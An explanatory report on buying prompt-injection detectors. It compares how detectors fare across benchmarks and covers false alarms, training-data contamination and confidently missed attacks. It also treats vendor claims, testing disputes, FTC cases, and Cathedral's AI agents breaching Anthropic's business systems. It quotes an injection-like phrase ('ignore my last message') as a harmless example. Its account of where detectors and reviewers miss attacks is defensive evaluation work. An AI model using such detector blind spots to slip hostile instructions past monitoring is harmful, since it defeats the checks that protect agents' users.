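Protect AI's second detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a buyer who tested it on web text would have been satisfied with it. In AgentDojo, it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The harmless outputs that it and other detectors flagged contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a one-line message confirming a new password.

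False alarms add up because an agent reads several outputs per task, an average of 3.5 in AgentDojo. If a detector flags 30% of outputs at random, about 71% of tasks will contain at least one false alarm, close to what Liu measured. Even at a 1% false positive rate, an agent that reads five records per request would fail on nearly 5% of honest requests.

A detector that raised many false alarms in one agent benchmark usually did so in the other. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For rankings by detection rate, it was only 0.28, and between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01. The shop can therefore learn a lot by running a detector on its own past records, which requires no attacks. It would learn much less from a detection rate measured on somebody else's benchmark.

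### Training on the test

PIGuard came first on BIPIA but caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. Its developers had published their training data, so Liu could search it for copies of the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training set and 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

The developers followed standard practice by keeping the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing out of PIGuard's training data. But the training and test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's 95.1% mostly shows that it can recognise attacks like those it has already seen.

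Training on the attacks didn't help PIGuard much. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine.

Horizon-Labs' developers trained their detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks, yet the detector scored highest on both agent tests. A buyer should therefore ask a seller what kind of input the detector was trained on and whether it resembles what the buyer's agent reads.

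Reviewers who aren't selling the tool can make the same mistake. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails in 2025 using BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detected planted instructions effectively. A buyer who followed that advice could have ended up with a detector that stopped more than half of an agent's tasks.

Liu's figures probably overstate how well all the detectors work. The attacks were fixed and public, whereas a determined opponent would adapt, and Liu chose each threshold using the test data. Both agent benchmarks are also simulations, and real records are messier. The differences between detectors are probably too large for these problems to explain.

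### Harmless messages that look like attacks

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) concentrates on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. For example, a customer who writes "ignore my last message and cancel order 124 instead" is making a legitimate request that is worded like a prompt injection.

They trained three detectors themselves and tested four existing ones. Their best detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models.

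Changing the threshold couldn't fix this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. The lowest rate they reached was about 23%. Most of the wrongly flagged prompts scored close to the maximum, so a slightly higher threshold would have spared few of them.

The researchers also added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had written themselves, but not on those from public collections. A vendor that tests its repairs only on its own examples could easily believe it had solved the problem.

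The four existing detectors, at their normal settings, did as follows:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (large) | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |

Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't predict how many honest customers the shop would block. A shop selling shoes would receive far fewer such messages than a company selling security software. Llama Guard's developers built it to recognise harmful content in general, so its low detection rate here isn't a fair measure of how well it does its main job.

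### Confident mistakes

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives the shop reason to doubt that having staff read messages with borderline scores would catch missed attacks. Biswas set Protect AI's second detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 to flag 1% of harmless prompts on a simple benchmark, then kept those settings for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

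The detectors assigned an average attack probability of 1% or less to the attacks they missed, so staff who read only the uncertain cases would rarely see these attacks. Checking a random sample of the messages that passed would work better, but attacks are so rare that staff would have to read a great many messages.

Developers often check how closely a detector's scores match reality by averaging the error over all inputs. For one detector and one group of attacks, this average error was 0.06, but the error on the attacks alone was 0.91. Including the harmless inputs hid the problem, as it does when measuring accuracy.

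### What follows for paid products

These studies cover only models that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. Liu left out commercial services because they are closed. Protect AI's detectors are effectively abandoned, as is LLM Guard. Meta gives away Prompt Guard and Llama Guard.

None of these results shows that Check Point's or F5's guardrail makes the same mistakes, and Palo Alto Networks may have replaced Protect AI's old detector in its own suite. But a paid product can contain a free detector, so the shop should ask which model the product uses and when the vendor last retrained it.

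Newer detectors seem to work better. None of the six detectors from 2023 and 2024 caught more than 28% of attacks in AgentDojo at a 1% false positive rate, while six of the nine from 2025 and 2026 caught more than 60%. A product that a vendor built around a good detector two years ago may be poor by current standards.

Buyers can also compare paid tools with the best free detectors. If the shop ran Horizon-Labs' free detector and a paid guardrail on the same messages, and the free one caught as many attacks with no more false alarms, the shop would be paying only for support, updates and convenience, which can still be worth buying.

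### Choosing the test

A seller can mislead buyers with accurate figures. In AgentDojo, PIGuard caught about 74% of attacks at its normal setting, but it also flagged 20% of harmless outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 2.1% of attacks. Both detection rates are accurate, but a seller has an incentive to advertise the higher one.

The choice of test can greatly affect a detector's score. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a detector developed by Quickium, the Brazilian technology company where most of them work. The detector had an F1 score of 0.92 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the company. One of its components scored 0.87 on those prompts but only 0.67 on 200 prompts from a public benchmark.

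They call the small test a feasibility check, acknowledge that some of its attacks may resemble the training data, and report that larger language models did better on the public benchmark. A buyer who saw only the 0.92 figure would miss these caveats.

Luck can also inflate scores on small tests. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a detector, each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the developer tests each version on 50 new prompts and reports only the best score, that score will average about 96%.

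Neves and colleagues also review earlier work in which developers usually reported better results for their own tools than for competitors' tools. NVIDIA researchers reported an F1 of 0.96 for their own classifier and 0.30 for Meta's Prompt Guard. The developer of the Mirror detector reported 0.92 for Mirror and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. Meta reported that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. These results can all be true because the tests used different data and measures.

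Competition for money adds to the pressure. *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* (Shread, 2022) reports on a panel that Joseph Hubback led after interviewing security chiefs. The panel said investors push vendors to launch quickly and sales teams push them to make bold claims. A founder racing to reach $3 million in revenue, as in the earlier example, might give in because a careful statement about false alarms could lose her sales that the company needs to survive.

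One panellist, a former managing director at JPMorgan Chase, thought customers' systems were too complicated for any single tool to do what the advertising promised. He rejected the suggestion that vendors set out to build bad products. Another pointed out that a product can work in one environment and fail in the next, as Liu later found with detectors. On this view, vendors may believe their own claims, and punishing dishonest vendors would solve only part of the problem.

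### Contracts that forbid publication

Customers could correct exaggerated claims by publishing their own results, but some software contracts forbid it. People call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s.

Network Associates, which then owned McAfee, used a contract clause to bar customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its permission. It cited the clause when it demanded a retraction from a magazine that had criticised its firewall. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ruled that the company's wording was deceptive. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing what they bought, but it may not help a company that negotiates a contract for an AI guardrail.

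Amazon is more open. The terms of its cloud service have let customers publish comparative tests if the customers give enough detail for others to repeat the tests and accept that Amazon may test their products in return. The shop could ask a startup for the same right before signing. A vendor confident in its detector would give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would be some evidence that the vendor lacks that confidence.

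### Security test laboratories

NSS Labs, a Texas company, spent years attacking security products in its laboratory and publishing the results. It sold its reports to corporate customers, so buyers shared the cost of testing.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS from publishing a test of its software. CrowdStrike said that the test was incomplete and that NSS had breached CrowdStrike's terms by obtaining the product through a reseller. A federal judge refused to block the report, and NSS published it with a poor rating for CrowdStrike.

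In September 2018, NSS filed its own lawsuit, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) of conspiring to restrict independent tests. Testers and vendors had founded AMTSO in 2008 to agree on fair methods. Its new standard asked testers to announce their plans and give vendors a chance to respond. NSS alleged that vendors were using the standard to avoid tests they didn't control. AMTSO's defenders said its rules were voluntary and protected vendors from careless testing.

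The vendors' complaints had some merit. In May 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike and retracted the 2017 results, admitting that they were inaccurate and that it had tested the product without properly turning on its protection. NSS dropped the other case late that year and closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic.

It is hard to decide how much say vendors should have in tests of their products. If they can veto a test, buyers will see mainly flattering results, but a tester who refuses their help may configure a product wrongly. Sheltron, for example, lets users label the kind of text it is checking. In Liu's study, it flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs with a general label but only 4.4% with the correct one. A tester who missed that setting would have judged the product unfairly.

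A reasonable compromise would let each vendor configure its product before the test and publish a reply afterwards, but not see the attacks in advance or withdraw from the test. The laboratory would also need money for lawyers, which a group of insurers or large buyers could pay more easily than a small firm that depends on report sales.

Test laboratories for ordinary security software survived NSS, and AMTSO still exists, so independent testing can work commercially.

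### False advertising

American law already forbids sellers from making claims they can't support. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than guessing, and that the underlying model could judge only academic writing effectively. The case closely resembles the problem with guardrails because the detector, like PIGuard, worked best on the kind of text it had been trained on.

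Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence and to notify customers, but paid no fine. Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners, settled another FTC case in November 2024. The FTC said Evolv had exaggerated its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. It cited a school where a scanner missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, a remedy that would also suit buyers of bad guardrails.

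The FTC has also acted against sellers of security services. In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million, and its software supplier Support.com $10 million, over a computer check that reported signs of malware whenever a customer answered yes to any of four simple questions. Many customers then paid for repairs they didn't need.

These cases set some limit on what sellers can say, but they came after customers had already bought the products. The FTC also needs evidence that a claim is false or unsupported, which is easiest to find when the seller gives a number, as Workado did with its 98%. A vendor that promises only "industry-leading protection" runs much less risk, so strict enforcement without independent tests could encourage sellers to publish less.

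### Cathedral and Anthropic

A security company can exaggerate a threat as well as its product's ability to stop it. In October 2026, Anthropic accused Cathedral, a young American startup, of exaggerating the threat after Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems.

Cathedral had good commercial reasons to seek attention. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, founded it to build offensive and defensive AI tools for the American military. It had raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation that summer, according to *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had reasons to play the matter down, since its stock market debut was less than a month away.

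Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's systems through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test was part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

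Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours. In its report, it described the result as a wake-up call for every American company, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). It also said it had followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

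凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. If so, the 12 hours in which Cathedral says it breached Anthropic's internal systems may cover only the attempt that worked. A seller does something similar when it reports only its best result from several tests.

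The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem and Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although connected software creates the same risk for almost everyone. His assessment supports Cathedral's claim about the weakness, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules or disclosed all its activity. An outsider with access to both companies' logs could check that.

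Neither company publicly named the software involved, so other customers can't tell from the published accounts whether they had the same weakness. Anthropic said it had switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed a fix.
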